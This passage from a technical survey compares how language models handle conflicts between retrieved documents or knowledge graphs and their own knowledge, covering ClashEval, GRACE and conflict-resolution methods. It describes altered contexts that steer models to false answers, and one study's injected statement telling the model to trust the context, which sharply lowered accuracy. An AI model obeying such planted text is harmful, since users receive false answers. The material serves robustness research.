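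The models kept their original answers far more often when the prompt also included a passage supporting those answers. With one passage supporting the answer and one contradicting it, ChatGPT kept its answer 43.0% of the time and GPT-4 65.4%. However, the original answer was sometimes wrong, so a model that changed its answer could have been correcting a mistake. These rates therefore don't show how often the models replaced a true answer with a false one.

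### Documents altered by degrees

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) separated these two cases. They used GPT-4o to write questions from web pages in six domains, then altered the answer in each page by different amounts.

| Domain | Questions | Source | How the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | 249 | UpToDate, a medical reference site | Multiplied by ten factors from 0.1 to 10 |
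| News | 238 | Associated Press, March 2024 | The same ten factors |
| Olympic records | 191 | Wikipedia | The same ten factors |
| Dates | 200 | Wikipedia | Moved by up to 100 years either way |
| Names | 200 | Wikipedia | Bob Green becomes Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface |
| Places | 200 | Wikipedia | Miami becomes Fort Lauderdale, Marisole or Miameme |

These counts add up to 1,278, but the paper gives a total of 1,294. The three versions of a name or place contain a slight, a significant and a comical change.

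Each model answered every question without a document (closed-book), then with the original document and with the altered ones. The standard prompt told the model to answer using the retrieved context but did not forbid it from using other knowledge. The first three columns below cover cases where the closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong. The last column covers cases where the closed-book answer was wrong and the document was right.

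| Model | Adopted the wrong answer | Kept its right answer | Gave some other answer | Adopted a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 84.1% |

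GPT-4o replaced a right answer with a wrong one almost twice as often as Claude Opus. The two models had nearly the same closed-book accuracy, at 46.7% and 46.3%, so prior knowledge does not explain the difference. They were also equally good at using right documents, so Claude Opus's resistance to wrong documents did not make it worse at correcting its answers.

The paper also reports a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o and 15.7% for Claude Opus, half the rates in the table. These two figures are shares of all cases, including those where the document was right.

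The rates also come from a test in which most documents are wrong and each prompt contains only one document. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents on similar subjects, GPT-4o adopted wrong answers less often, down from 58.2% to 38.3% (the single-document rate differs slightly from the one in the table). Claude Opus's rate fell from 28.7% to 23.7%, but it also adopted right answers less often, down from 90.1% to 77.8%. The extra documents made the models less likely to repeat the altered one, partly because they used any single document less.

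### Plausible values and uncertain models

Models followed the document less often when the altered value was further from their own answer, and more often when their confidence in that answer was lower. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the words of its closed-book answer.

One of their questions asks for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation in adults. The right answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. With a document, it answered as follows:

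| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o accepted both the correction to 30 mg and the false dose of 45 mg, but not a dose ten times too high or too low. Moderate errors may therefore be the most dangerous ones in such a document. This pattern is only a tendency, since GPT-4o rejected 12 mg, which is closer to its own answer than 45 mg is.

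Models followed the document less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answer. In the domain where confidence had the largest effect, the rate of following the document fell by 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the probability of that answer. At that rate, a model that gave "20 mg" a probability of 90% would follow the document 18 points less often than one that gave it 50%. In the domain where confidence had the smallest effect, the difference would be 4 points.

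Wu and colleagues used this pattern to correct the models' answers. They ranked the model's confidence in its closed-book answer among all its closed-book answers, did the same for its answer with the document, and kept the answer that ranked higher. When exactly one source was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The model wrongly followed the document in 10.7% of cases, down from 30.4%, but wrongly kept its own answer in 8.5%, up from 2.1%. The method also needs word probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

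GPT-4 followed the document less often when prompted to use its own judgement, and its confidence then had more effect on whether it followed the document.

### The same test on a knowledge graph

ClashEval uses ordinary text, but *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro's 2025–26 master's thesis at Politecnico di Milano, applies the idea to WebQSP. Dell'Oro changed the answer entities in 1,462 questions and made the same change wherever those entities appeared in the graph. A language model wrote slight, significant and comical versions of most names. Benjamin Franklin could become Thomas Washington, Yi Zhou or Benjamjam Franklerford. A fourth version replaced the name with a meaningless string of eight characters.

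The thesis tested Think-on-Graph, RoG and a related method, Graph Constrained Reasoning (GCR). In GCR, a trained model writes whole paths, and at each step the system allows only words that continue a real path in the graph. This prevents GCR from inventing paths, whereas 16% of the relation paths that RoG wrote did not exist in the graph. Dell'Oro left Think-on-Graph out of the main comparison because it found no path for 77% of the questions with the small model GPT-4.1-nano and for half of them with GPT-4.1.

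The table shows how often the final answer matched the altered graph. It covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without the graph and for which the retriever found a path to the altered answer.

| Reader and retriever | Slight | Significant | Comical | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, GCR | 72% | 59% | 69% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, RoG | 57% | 46% | 50% | 8% |
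| GPT-4.1, GCR | 72% | 76% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, RoG | 53% | 49% | 51% | 16% |

The effect of plausibility only partly holds for triples. All four combinations followed random characters far less often than names. GPT-4.1-nano also followed significant changes less often than slight ones, but it followed comical names more often than significant changes, possibly because the comical "Benjamjam Franklerford" still resembles the original name, while the significant change "Yi Zhou" doesn't. GPT-4.1 showed no clear trend across the first three degrees, but Dell'Oro tested it on only 86 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

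The thesis did not measure the models' confidence, so it can't show whether less certain models follow triples more. With GCR and slight changes, GPT-4.1-nano followed the graph on 72% of the questions it had answered correctly and 67% of those it had answered wrongly. If the model was less confident in its wrong answers, ClashEval's pattern would predict the opposite order. But this is a poor test of confidence, partly because WebQSP's answer key is unreliable. Of 100 "wrong" answers that Dell'Oro checked by hand, 44 were correct.

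The prompt makes these rates hard to compare with ClashEval's. It included an instruction to answer "based solely on the reasoning paths" and a caution that the answer might be incorrect or incomprehensible. A model that repeated a false triple was therefore following instructions, and the more surprising result is how often the models didn't. With RoG, GPT-4.1-nano returned the original answer to between 24% and 31% of these questions when the graph contained altered names. Dell'Oro also compares the results with a ClashEval rate of 31.3% for GPT-4o, but that is Claude Opus's rate. GPT-4o's was 60.8%, above all the RoG results and below most of the GCR ones.

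The altered graph may also have contained clues that it was wrong. If Denmark becomes Norway throughout the Sydney graph, the path still runs through Copenhagen, and a model that knows Copenhagen is in Denmark has a reason to doubt the last triple. Xie and colleagues' crude swaps left the same kind of clue, such as the Washington Monument being in London.

### Three situations that look like one

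Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies disagree partly because they tested different situations. According to this account, the quality of the document matters most when the model sees it before answering. How well the model knows the fact matters most when it has already given its own answer before the document arrives, and the instruction matters most when the prompt specifies which source to trust.

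The experiments used 450 questions about Wikidata facts, mostly on creative works, and divided them into three groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The false context was a single confident sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The test of instructions used 100 of the questions. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer, little-known subjects | After its own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
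|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the models were given the sentence alone, the subject's popularity made little difference, except for Llama. Once the models had given their own answers, four of the five were clearly less likely to follow the sentence when the subject was well known. This resembles ClashEval's finding about confidence, if popularity is treated as a proxy for the model's confidence.

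The instruction in the prompt had the largest effect. All five models gave the false answer every time when told to use only the document. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the three commercial models rarely gave the false answer. Gemini, which seldom rejected the false answer in the other conditions, evidently could do so when instructed.

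High rates in the first column don't always mean that the model gave up a right answer, because the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without the false sentence. Accepting a document is reasonable for a model that doesn't know the answer. In a further test, closer to ClashEval's measure, the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer, then gave the false sentence and repeated the question. On questions that the models had answered correctly, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 98.2% of the time, Claude 93.2% and Llama 56.6%.

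The study attributes the disagreement between the 2021 and 2023 experiments to coherent passages being more convincing than crude swaps, but it doesn't test this explanation. Xie and colleagues compared both kinds of passage on the same models, and their results support it. Longpre and colleagues also used models trained on the questions they asked, though, so coherence is probably not the whole reason.

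### Whether models notice a wrong document

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and three Claude models on 2,250 questions with altered contexts. The alterations swapped entities, shifted dates, added contradictions or inserted distracting evidence. With an ordinary retrieval prompt, Gemini answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 84.9% with unaltered contexts. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 scored between 76.0% and 79.4% on the altered contexts. Gemini wrote the alterations, and they may have suited its weaknesses, so these scores don't show that the Claude models resist altered contexts better.

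Gemini scored 44.7% with no context, so even the altered contexts helped on average. Many still contained enough true evidence to answer the question. In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues took 500 questions about common misconceptions and supplied the misconception as the context, for example that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Accuracy was 15.0%. They did not ask the same questions without a context, so it isn't clear how much the false context lowered accuracy.

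They then used a prompt that has the model write down the answer the context supports and the answer from its own knowledge, compare them, find the claim that causes any disagreement, and choose an answer. This raised accuracy on the misconceptions to 62.0% and Gemini's accuracy on the altered contexts from 63.0% to 78.1%. Simply telling Gemini to override the context when the context conflicted with established facts achieved 73.5%, so most of the improvement came from asking it to check the context against those facts.

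The longer procedure lowered Gemini's accuracy on unaltered contexts from 84.9% to 67.2%. It would therefore lower the overall accuracy of a system whose documents are mostly right.

The written comparison doesn't always show how the model decided. When Chen and colleagues inserted a statement that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the context, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The comparison procedure had improved the Claude models' scores by two to five points, but the same insertion barely changed their accuracy, so their answers may not have depended on the reasoning they wrote down.

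Neither study from 2026 shows that newer models resist false context better by default. GPT-5.5's rate of 98.2% is far above the 60.8% for GPT-4o in ClashEval, but the tests differ too much to show that resistance has become worse. ClashEval includes many absurd values, which models tend to reject, and places the false answer in a longer document. The newer commercial models can resist when told to distrust the document, but a user who gives that instruction must already suspect that the document is wrong.

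## What GRACE shows when only the graph context changes

A model that rejects false contexts may also reject true ones, so a useful test has to include both. ClashEval included both using documents. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) does so using knowledge graphs, and adds graphs that lack the answer and graphs that support two answers. Its benchmark, GRACE, takes questions from LC-QuAD 2.0 and facts from Wikidata. Each question comes with four versions of one subgraph, which differ only in the edges that lead to the answer.

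Applied to the last step of the Sydney question, the four versions would look like this:

| Version | Triples giving Copenhagen's country | Answer the graph supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (Copenhagen, country, Denmark) | Denmark |
| Missing edge | none | none |
| Wrong edge | (Copenhagen, country, Norway) | Norway |
| Both edges | (Copenhagen, country, Denmark) and (Copenhagen, country, Norway) | Denmark or Norway |

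The true answer is Denmark every time. A model that knows where Copenhagen is could answer all four correctly, and any difference between its answers comes from the graph. Some of GRACE's wrong edges are much cruder than this one. One lists Vladimir Lenin instead of James Watson as the writer of *The Double Helix*.

The score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and counts an abstention as zero:

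score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / questions

A system that gets 60 questions right, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 15 scores 60 − 25 = 35. An answer with probability q of being right adds q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 to the score on average, so answering raises the expected score only when q is above one half.

The main experiments use 675 questions, which make 2,700 prompts, and two open models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Without a graph, both models were right about as often as they were wrong. Qwen answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and 44.6% wrongly. Llama answered 39.6% correctly and 39.4% wrongly, and declined to answer the other 21.0%.

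### Thirteen ways of settling a conflict

Pham Van and Tran compared thirteen methods. The two simplest are single prompts. The context-only reader may use only the graph, while the plain reader may also use its own knowledge and is told that neither source is automatically authoritative. Self-Route uses the model's own knowledge only when the context has no answer. FaithfulRAG uses that knowledge to find conflicts, but then answers from the context.

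*TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang) also favours the context. It extracts triples from the retrieved text, collects paths that seem relevant to the question, and measures the entropy of the model's answer with and without each path. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words. The system keeps the paths that raise entropy by more than a set amount, on the theory that these paths correct an error in what the model has learned. With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy on four question sets was 78.8%, compared with 68.6% for ordinary retrieval. But a false triple can also raise entropy when the model would otherwise answer correctly, so the filter may keep the Norway triple.

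Two methods leave the choice to the model. InstructRAG prompts the model to write out its reasoning about the evidence, and universal self-consistency (USC) samples several answers and prompts the model to pick the most consistent one.

Two other methods start from the model's memory. GenRead has the model write its own background passages and never shows it the retrieved graph. *Astute RAG* (2024) combines memory with retrieval without training the model. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), the model writes passages from memory, then groups them with the retrieved ones, keeping track of where each came from. It drafts an answer from each group and chooses the one that seems most reliable.

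The last four methods need access to the model's internals, so Pham Van and Tran ran them only on Llama. Context-aware decoding (CAD), AdaCAD and CK-PLUG change the probabilities of the words in the answer. CK-PLUG does this by weighing the two sources by the model's uncertainty. TCR, introduced in *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), estimates whether the context is relevant, whether it is factually consistent with the question and whether the model could answer unaided. It passes these estimates to the model as a trained soft prompt.

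| Method | Qwen, correct graph | Qwen, wrong edge | Llama, correct graph | Llama, wrong edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-only reader | 71.1 | −66.7 | 53.3 | −18.5 |
| Plain reader | 70.5 | −63.9 | 55.7 | −19.1 |
| FaithfulRAG | 71.4 | −74.1 | 60.9 | −66.4 |
| TruthfulRAG | 68.0 | −70.7 | 58.1 | −58.1 |
| Self-Route | 67.4 | −60.7 | 64.3 | −57.8 |
| InstructRAG | 64.0 | −58.7 | 60.7 | −46.4 |
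| USC | 71.6 | −56.9 | 61.8 | −35.6 |
| Astute RAG | 40.1 | −8.4 | 21.5 | −8.9 |
| GenRead | 1.2 | −1.5 | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| CK-PLUG | not run | not run | 53.3 | −41.3 |
| TCR | not run | not run | 56.7 | −41.5 |
| CAD | not run | not run | 60.3 | −45.5 |
| AdaCAD | not run | not run | 66.8 | −61.5 |

With Qwen, the first seven methods scored 64 to 72 on correct graphs and −57 to −74 on graphs with a wrong edge. Astute RAG and GenRead avoided the large losses but gained much less from correct graphs, so no method did well on both kinds of graph.

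The damage was much smaller when the correct edge was also present. Qwen's plain reader scored 46.5 with both edges and 37.3 with the correct edge missing. Across all four versions, Llama's plain reader scored 27.5, higher than any of the other twelve methods, so the more elaborate procedures didn't improve on a simple prompt. TCR may have been at a disadvantage because Ye and colleagues released no trained version, so Pham Van and Tran had to train their own.

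### Known answers that the graph suppresses

A wrong edge does the most avoidable harm on questions the model answers correctly without a graph. When the graph had a wrong edge, the plain reader got only 8.2% of those questions right with Qwen and 12.0% with Llama. Qwen mostly gave a wrong answer (72.4%), while Llama mostly abstained (68.2%).

When an edge was missing, the plain reader still answered 66.2% of these questions correctly with Qwen and 68.3% with Llama, and it abstained on nearly all the rest. A model therefore fails to use some of what it knows when the graph is missing an edge, and most of it when the graph contains a false answer.

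The prompt explicitly allowed the model to use its own knowledge, so it doesn't explain this the way Canedo's strict prompt explained the low scores without facts. It may still have encouraged the model to abstain, because it was written for a multiple-choice test, mentions options that the questions here don't have, and tells the model to reply "INSUFFICIENT" if neither source supports an answer.

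### GraphRAG and similar systems on altered graphs

In a separate multiple-choice test, Pham Van and Tran compared plain retrieval, Microsoft's GraphRAG, LightRAG and RAPTOR, which organises passages into a tree of summaries. Qwen answered the questions with all four systems. Each of the 3,400 questions had four options, including "insufficient information". The table shows how often each system chose the true answer.

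| System | Correct graph | Answer edge missing | Answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 68.5% | 40.7% | 16.8% |
| GraphRAG | 71.2% | 36.2% | 15.8% |
| LightRAG | 60.9% | 38.5% | 11.5% |
| RAPTOR | 68.0% | 44.3% | 21.7% |
| Plain retrieval with a router | 59.5% | 56.5% | 55.5% |

The graph-based systems were no more robust than plain retrieval when the answer was missing or replaced. Extra entities did less harm, and adding well-connected ones near the answer raised GraphRAG's accuracy from 71.2% to 77.1%.

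Without any context, Qwen could correctly answer only 226 of the questions. When the graph contained a false answer to one of these, GraphRAG chose it 38% of the time, LightRAG 46% and plain retrieval 23%.

The router is a classifier that sends each question either to the model's own knowledge or to the retrieved context. It preserved 99% of the answers that Qwen knew. On the other questions, it scored 57% with correct graphs, while plain retrieval scored 66%. The router scored lower because it sent some of these questions to the model's own knowledge when the graph had the answer.

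The multiple-choice format makes the router look better than it would in ordinary use. The router scored 55.5% when the answer was replaced, but Qwen could name only 6.6% of the answers unaided, so Qwen must often have recognised or guessed the right option.

### Why a fixed rule gives a straight line

Whether a method is worth using depends on how often the context is right. Let f be the share of questions that come with a correct context, and suppose that the rest come with a wrong one. The overall score is an average over questions, so it splits into two parts:

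score(f) = f × (score on correct contexts) + (1 − f) × (score on wrong contexts)

A fixed rule doesn't use f. If the correct contexts are of the same kind at every value of f, and so are the wrong ones, both scores in the formula stay constant. The overall score then changes linearly with f, from the score on wrong contexts at f = 0 to the score on correct contexts at f = 1.

A rule that scores +70 on correct contexts and −65 on wrong ones, much like Qwen's plain reader, has an overall score of 70f − 65(1 − f) = 135f − 65, where f is the share of contexts that are correct. When f is below 65/135, or 48%, never answering would score better. With Qwen, Astute RAG scores 48.5f − 8.4, which is higher than the first rule's score when f is below 65% and lower when f is above it.

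A user who knew f could pick the best rule for it, so the best available score at each f is given by the highest line. These scores form a curve that bends upwards, and any single rule falls below it wherever another rule does better. Pham Van and Tran conclude that a system needs an estimate of how often its contexts are right.

This argument leaves open the possibility that a fixed rule could do well at both ends. A method that always recognised a wrong context and always knew the true answer would score 100 throughout and would not need to know f. The straight lines on GRACE follow from the arithmetic, since Pham Van and Tran made their mixtures by combining correct and wrong versions of the same questions. The experiment does show that the tested methods score low at one end. In practice the two scores may change with f, for example if a better-maintained graph has fewer errors but they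 are harder to spot.

### Amplifying the context

Context-aware decoding was a response to models that ignored their context. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, give the example of a document which states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, LLaMA still answered two. Their method runs the model with and without the context and favours the words that the context makes more likely:

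adjusted p(word) ∝ p(word with context) × [p(word with context) / p(word without context)]^α

With α at zero, nothing changes. Larger values push the answer further towards the context.

Suppose that, without a graph, a model gives Denmark a probability of 0.9 and Norway 0.1. The wrong triple changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, so the model still answers Denmark under ordinary decoding. With α at 1, Denmark gets 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4 and Norway gets 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6. Dividing by their sum gives 0.2 and 0.8, so the model now answers Norway.

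Shi and colleagues would count that as a success on one of their tests, which uses Longpre and colleagues' passages with swapped names. The right answer in that test is the name in the passage, and they raised the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA from 9.6% to 37.7%. GRACE scores answers against the real world, so the same behaviour counts as an error.

A fixed α also does harm when the two sources agree. On the trivia set TriviaQA, context-aware decoding lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 85.7% to 40.2% in tests by Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*. They therefore set α separately for each word, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with the context (p) and without it (q):

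α = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more, so AdaCAD amplifies the context most when the context changes the model's prediction most. AdaCAD scored 82.5% on TriviaQA. Over six question sets it averaged 62.5%, compared with 60.4% for ordinary decoding and 49.1% for the fixed α.

In the example with Denmark and Norway, the divergence is about 0.06, so AdaCAD would barely change the probabilities and the model would still answer Denmark. Now suppose the model wrongly favours Norway as the location of Copenhagen, and the graph correctly places it in Denmark. This only swaps the two names, so the divergence is the same and AdaCAD pushes just as strongly towards the context. That push now helps, although it was harmful in the original example, because the divergence measures how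 far the sources disagree and the formula has no term for which of them is right.

Even with a symmetric measure, the divergence could depend on whether the model is right, because a model might be more confident when it is. Pham Van and Tran therefore measured α at the first word fragment of Llama's answers. It averaged 0.335 with a wrong edge and 0.284 with a correct graph, so a higher α was a weak sign that something was wrong. Among the wrong graphs, however, α averaged 0.345 when Llama's own answer was right and 0.343 when it was wrong. With Qwen, both figures were 0.169. The symmetry argument doesn't apply to CK-PLUG's measure of uncertainty, which isn't symmetric.

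The effect is clearest on the 267 questions that Llama could answer alone, when the graph had a wrong edge:

| Llama's response | Plain reader | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 19.9% | 47.9% | 69.7% |
| Abstention | 68.2% | 40.8% | 17.6% |
| Right answer | 12.0% | 11.2% | 12.7% |

Pham Van and Tran conclude that amplification turned abstentions into wrong answers without recovering what the model knew. With correct graphs, AdaCAD got 92.8% of the same questions right, compared with 81.1% for the plain reader.

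Some of the increase in wrong answers may come from the prompt. CAD and AdaCAD used AdaCAD's original prompt, while the plain reader's prompt told the model how to abstain. Ordinary decoding with AdaCAD's prompt would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the decoding method, but the comparison doesn't include it. The strength of the adjustment toward the context, set by α, can't fully explain the increase either, because AdaCAD gave more wrong answers than CAD even though its α never exceeds 0.693 and CAD's was fixed at 1.

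### Training a model to choose between sources

Another approach is to train the model on examples in which either source may be right. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, do this with TRACE, which gets its training examples from debates between models. The model to be trained proposes answers, a stronger model criticises them, and a third decides when to stop. The debates yield both correct answers and the wrong ones that tempted the model. Training then minimises, in simplified form,

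loss = −log p(correct answer) − λ log(1 − p(wrong answer))

The first term makes the correct answer more likely and the second makes the wrong one less likely. No debates take place after training, so the finished model answers in a single call.

TRACE scored higher than ordinary retrieval with both correct and wrong contexts. Huang and colleagues tested it on three sets of questions and measured how often the answer exactly matched the true one. With Qwen2.5 7B, it scored 87% to 91% with correct contexts, compared with 66% to 74% for ordinary retrieval. With wrong contexts, it scored 37% to 48%, compared with 8% to 13%. A fixed method can therefore improve accuracy with both kinds of context, though TRACE was still much less accurate with wrong ones.

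The model scored only 26% to 32% on the wrong-context questions when it had no context, so TRACE's higher scores can't come simply from ignoring the context. The altered passages may have contained useful clues, or the model may have learned during training what answers to such questions look like.

Some of the improvement came from writing complete answers. Training on conflicts made some models stop early and write "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States", so TRACE penalises stopping too soon. Removing that penalty lowered the average score from 65.5% to 61.4%, while removing the debates lowered it to 62.8%. TRACE's training leaves out questions whose answer is in neither source, so it doesn't teach the model when to abstain.

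On GRACE, Astute RAG with Llama 3.1 8B gained little from correct graphs and lost little from wrong ones. But Huang and colleagues found that, with the same model, it scored 65% to 78% with correct contexts and only 9% to 17% with wrong ones, below ordinary retrieval. The two studies used different contexts, scoring and ways of running the method, so whether Astute RAG favours the model's memory seems to depend on the set-up.

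*SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small controls that strengthen or weaken the model's feed-forward layers, which researchers often associate with stored facts. The controls adjust to the text as the model writes. Compared with ordinary retrieval, they raised the average score on six question sets from 56.0 to 67.0 with Qwen3 1.7B, but only from 75.1 to 75.9 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

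### Stating the model's knowledge and setting a prior

Pham Van and Tran's own method keeps the two sources apart until the last step:

1. The model reads the question and the graph and writes up to eight notes from its own knowledge, each in the form of a triple. A note may confirm or contradict a triple in the graph, add a fact or supply a missing link.
2. It writes notes five more times with some randomness. The system counts how many of the six runs produced each note, because a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
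3. A small trained network estimates how reliable each note is. The system then words the note accordingly, from "I am confident" to "I am not sure, but possibly".
4. The model reads the unchanged graph together with the notes. It reports the graph's answer and its own answer separately, states whether they conflict, and draws a conclusion.
5. A trained classifier, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The system gives the most probable answer if that probability is above one half, and otherwise abstains.

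For a question about the biologist Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser, all six runs produced the correct note naming Niko Tinbergen, and only one also produced the false note that Tinbergen's own adviser was Karl von Frisch.

Before choosing, the system adjusts the probabilities for its prior, π, which is how often the user expects the context to be right. The selector learned from data in which a quarter of the graphs were correct, so its built-in prior, π₀, is 0.25. For answers that come from the context, the adjustment is

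new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Suppose the selector gives Norway a probability of 0.40 when the prior is 0.25. Changing the prior to 0.90 raises the prior odds from 1/3 to 9, a factor of 27. Norway's odds rise by the same factor, from 2/3 to 18, which is a probability of about 0.95. The system now gives Norway as the answer, which was too unlikely at the lower prior. With a prior of 0.10, the probability would fall to 0.18.

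In this example the higher prior produces a wrong answer because π describes contexts in general and adds no evidence about Copenhagen. The adjustment is exact only if the selector's original probabilities are accurate and only the share of correct contexts has changed. It also doesn't change the probabilities of answers from the model's own knowledge. If Denmark had a probability of 0.55, it would stay at 0.55 when Norway rose to 0.95, although the two answers can't both be right.

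At the default prior of 0.25, the system scored 45.3 across all four graph versions with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for USC, the next best method. With Llama, it scored 35.0, compared with 27.5 for the plain reader. On wrong edges, it scored 17.9 with Qwen and −4.1 with Llama, far better than most of the other methods. On correct graphs, the system with Qwen scored about six points below the plain reader.

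When Pham Van and Tran mixed correct and wrong graphs and set π to the true share of correct ones, their method's lead over the best other method depended on that share. With Qwen, the lead was 25.7 points when 10% of the graphs were correct and 21.3 when half were. At 99%, it was 1.5 points and no longer statistically significant, since following the graph is then almost always right. A user would normally have to estimate the share, but a rough estimate may be enough, since Qwen's overall score on the four versions stayed between 43.4 and 45.3 for values of π from 0.10 to 0.50.

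Most of the gain came from the notes. Without them, Qwen's score fell to 23.6, about the same as the plain reader's 22.6, and Llama's fell to 20.6, below the plain reader's. When the graph had a wrong edge, the system with notes correctly answered 67.0% of the questions that Qwen knew and 32.2% of those that Llama knew. Asking a model to write down what it knows before it answers therefore recovers much of the knowledge that a wrong graph suppresses.

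The separate answers can also serve as a warning. When the graph contained a wrong edge, the system using Qwen reported a conflict in 76.9% of cases. It also reported a conflict for 12.7% of correct graphs, so users would sometimes have to check a correct fact. Pham Van and Tran did not test whether people notice such warnings or act on them.

### Where the method fails

The system needs a model that knows something about the subject. In a test on housing law, Qwen got 60.5% of the questions wrong without any context. The system scored 2.0 at its default prior, while the plain reader scored 11.4 and TruthfulRAG 18.7. Raising π to 0.99 increased the system's score to only 8.8.

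The model's memory can also be out of date. On questions about organisations, such as who runs or owns a company, the system scored 16.1 points below Qwen's plain reader when the graph was correct. It sometimes used an old fact from memory instead of the current one in the graph. Repeating the note-writing also doesn't help if the model is consistently wrong. In one case, all six runs named the wrong person as Dawkins's adviser.

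The selector's probabilities became unreliable on ClashEval, which uses ordinary text. In this test, 89% of the documents had been altered. With Llama, the selector gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right only 18% of the time. The system scored −29.1, better than the plain reader's −40.2 but well below GenRead's −9.5. GenRead never reads the documents and abstained on 62% of the questions, an approach that works well when nearly all the documents are wrong. With Qwen, the system tied with Astute RAG and beat the other ten methods by 13 to 33 points.

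An earlier version scored only 21.8 on Mintaka with Qwen, while InstructRAG scored 45.9. Its selector had learned from questions that ask for a single missing fact, and it treated the entities named in notes as possible answers. In Mintaka's comparisons and multi-step questions, those entities were usually only intermediate steps toward the answer. For example, it answered "Mississippi River" to a question about an author who had piloted steamboats. Pham Van and Tran later changed the selector, but a new type of question may again require retraining.

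Pham Van and Tran developed the system on the same GRACE questions they used to report its results, and they expect it to score lower elsewhere. Its scores may also be higher because the graph's wrong edges are crude. The false answer was "George Washington" in 101 of the 675 cases. Leaving these out hardly changed the overall scores, but other false answers are also easy to reject, such as Lenin as the author of *The Double Helix*. ClashEval found that models accept plausible errors more readily, so a graph with subtler mistakes could reduce the system's advantage.

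The system is also slower than the plain reader. It makes about twelve model calls per question and takes 5.2 seconds with Qwen, compared with 0.07 seconds for the plain reader.

All these results come from two modest-sized models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Qwen has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, and Llama has 8 billion. When the graph is wrong, Qwen tends to repeat the false answer, while Llama tends to abstain. Canedo also found large differences between six stronger models given the wrong subgraph, so the gains may not be the same size in other models.

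## Why context can outweigh memory inside the model

Pham Van and Tran found that a false edge can keep a model from giving a correct answer stored in its parameters. How the edge overrides that answer depends on how the model computes its next word.

### How a transformer scores the next word

The language models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer reads the prompt as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A stack of layers updates these hidden states, and each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

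Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each of its several heads weights the earlier tokens in its own way, so a head can copy a name from the prompt to the position where the model will write its answer. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, so it can't retrieve information from elsewhere in the prompt, but it can add associations learned in training, such as the link between Copenhagen and Denmark.

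Both parts add their output to the hidden state:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state of the final token with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each candidate word a score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities:

p(word) = exp(score of the word) / Σ exp(score of each candidate)

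Because the hidden state is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each head or feed-forward block contributed to a word's score.

Suppose someone changes the last triple of the Sydney graph to (Copenhagen, country, Sweden), and the model is about to name the country. The scores below are invented to illustrate how context competes with memory.

| Contribution | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
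| Recalled from training | 6 | 2 |
| Copied from the prompt | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 7 |
| Probability, if these are the only candidates | 27% | 73% |

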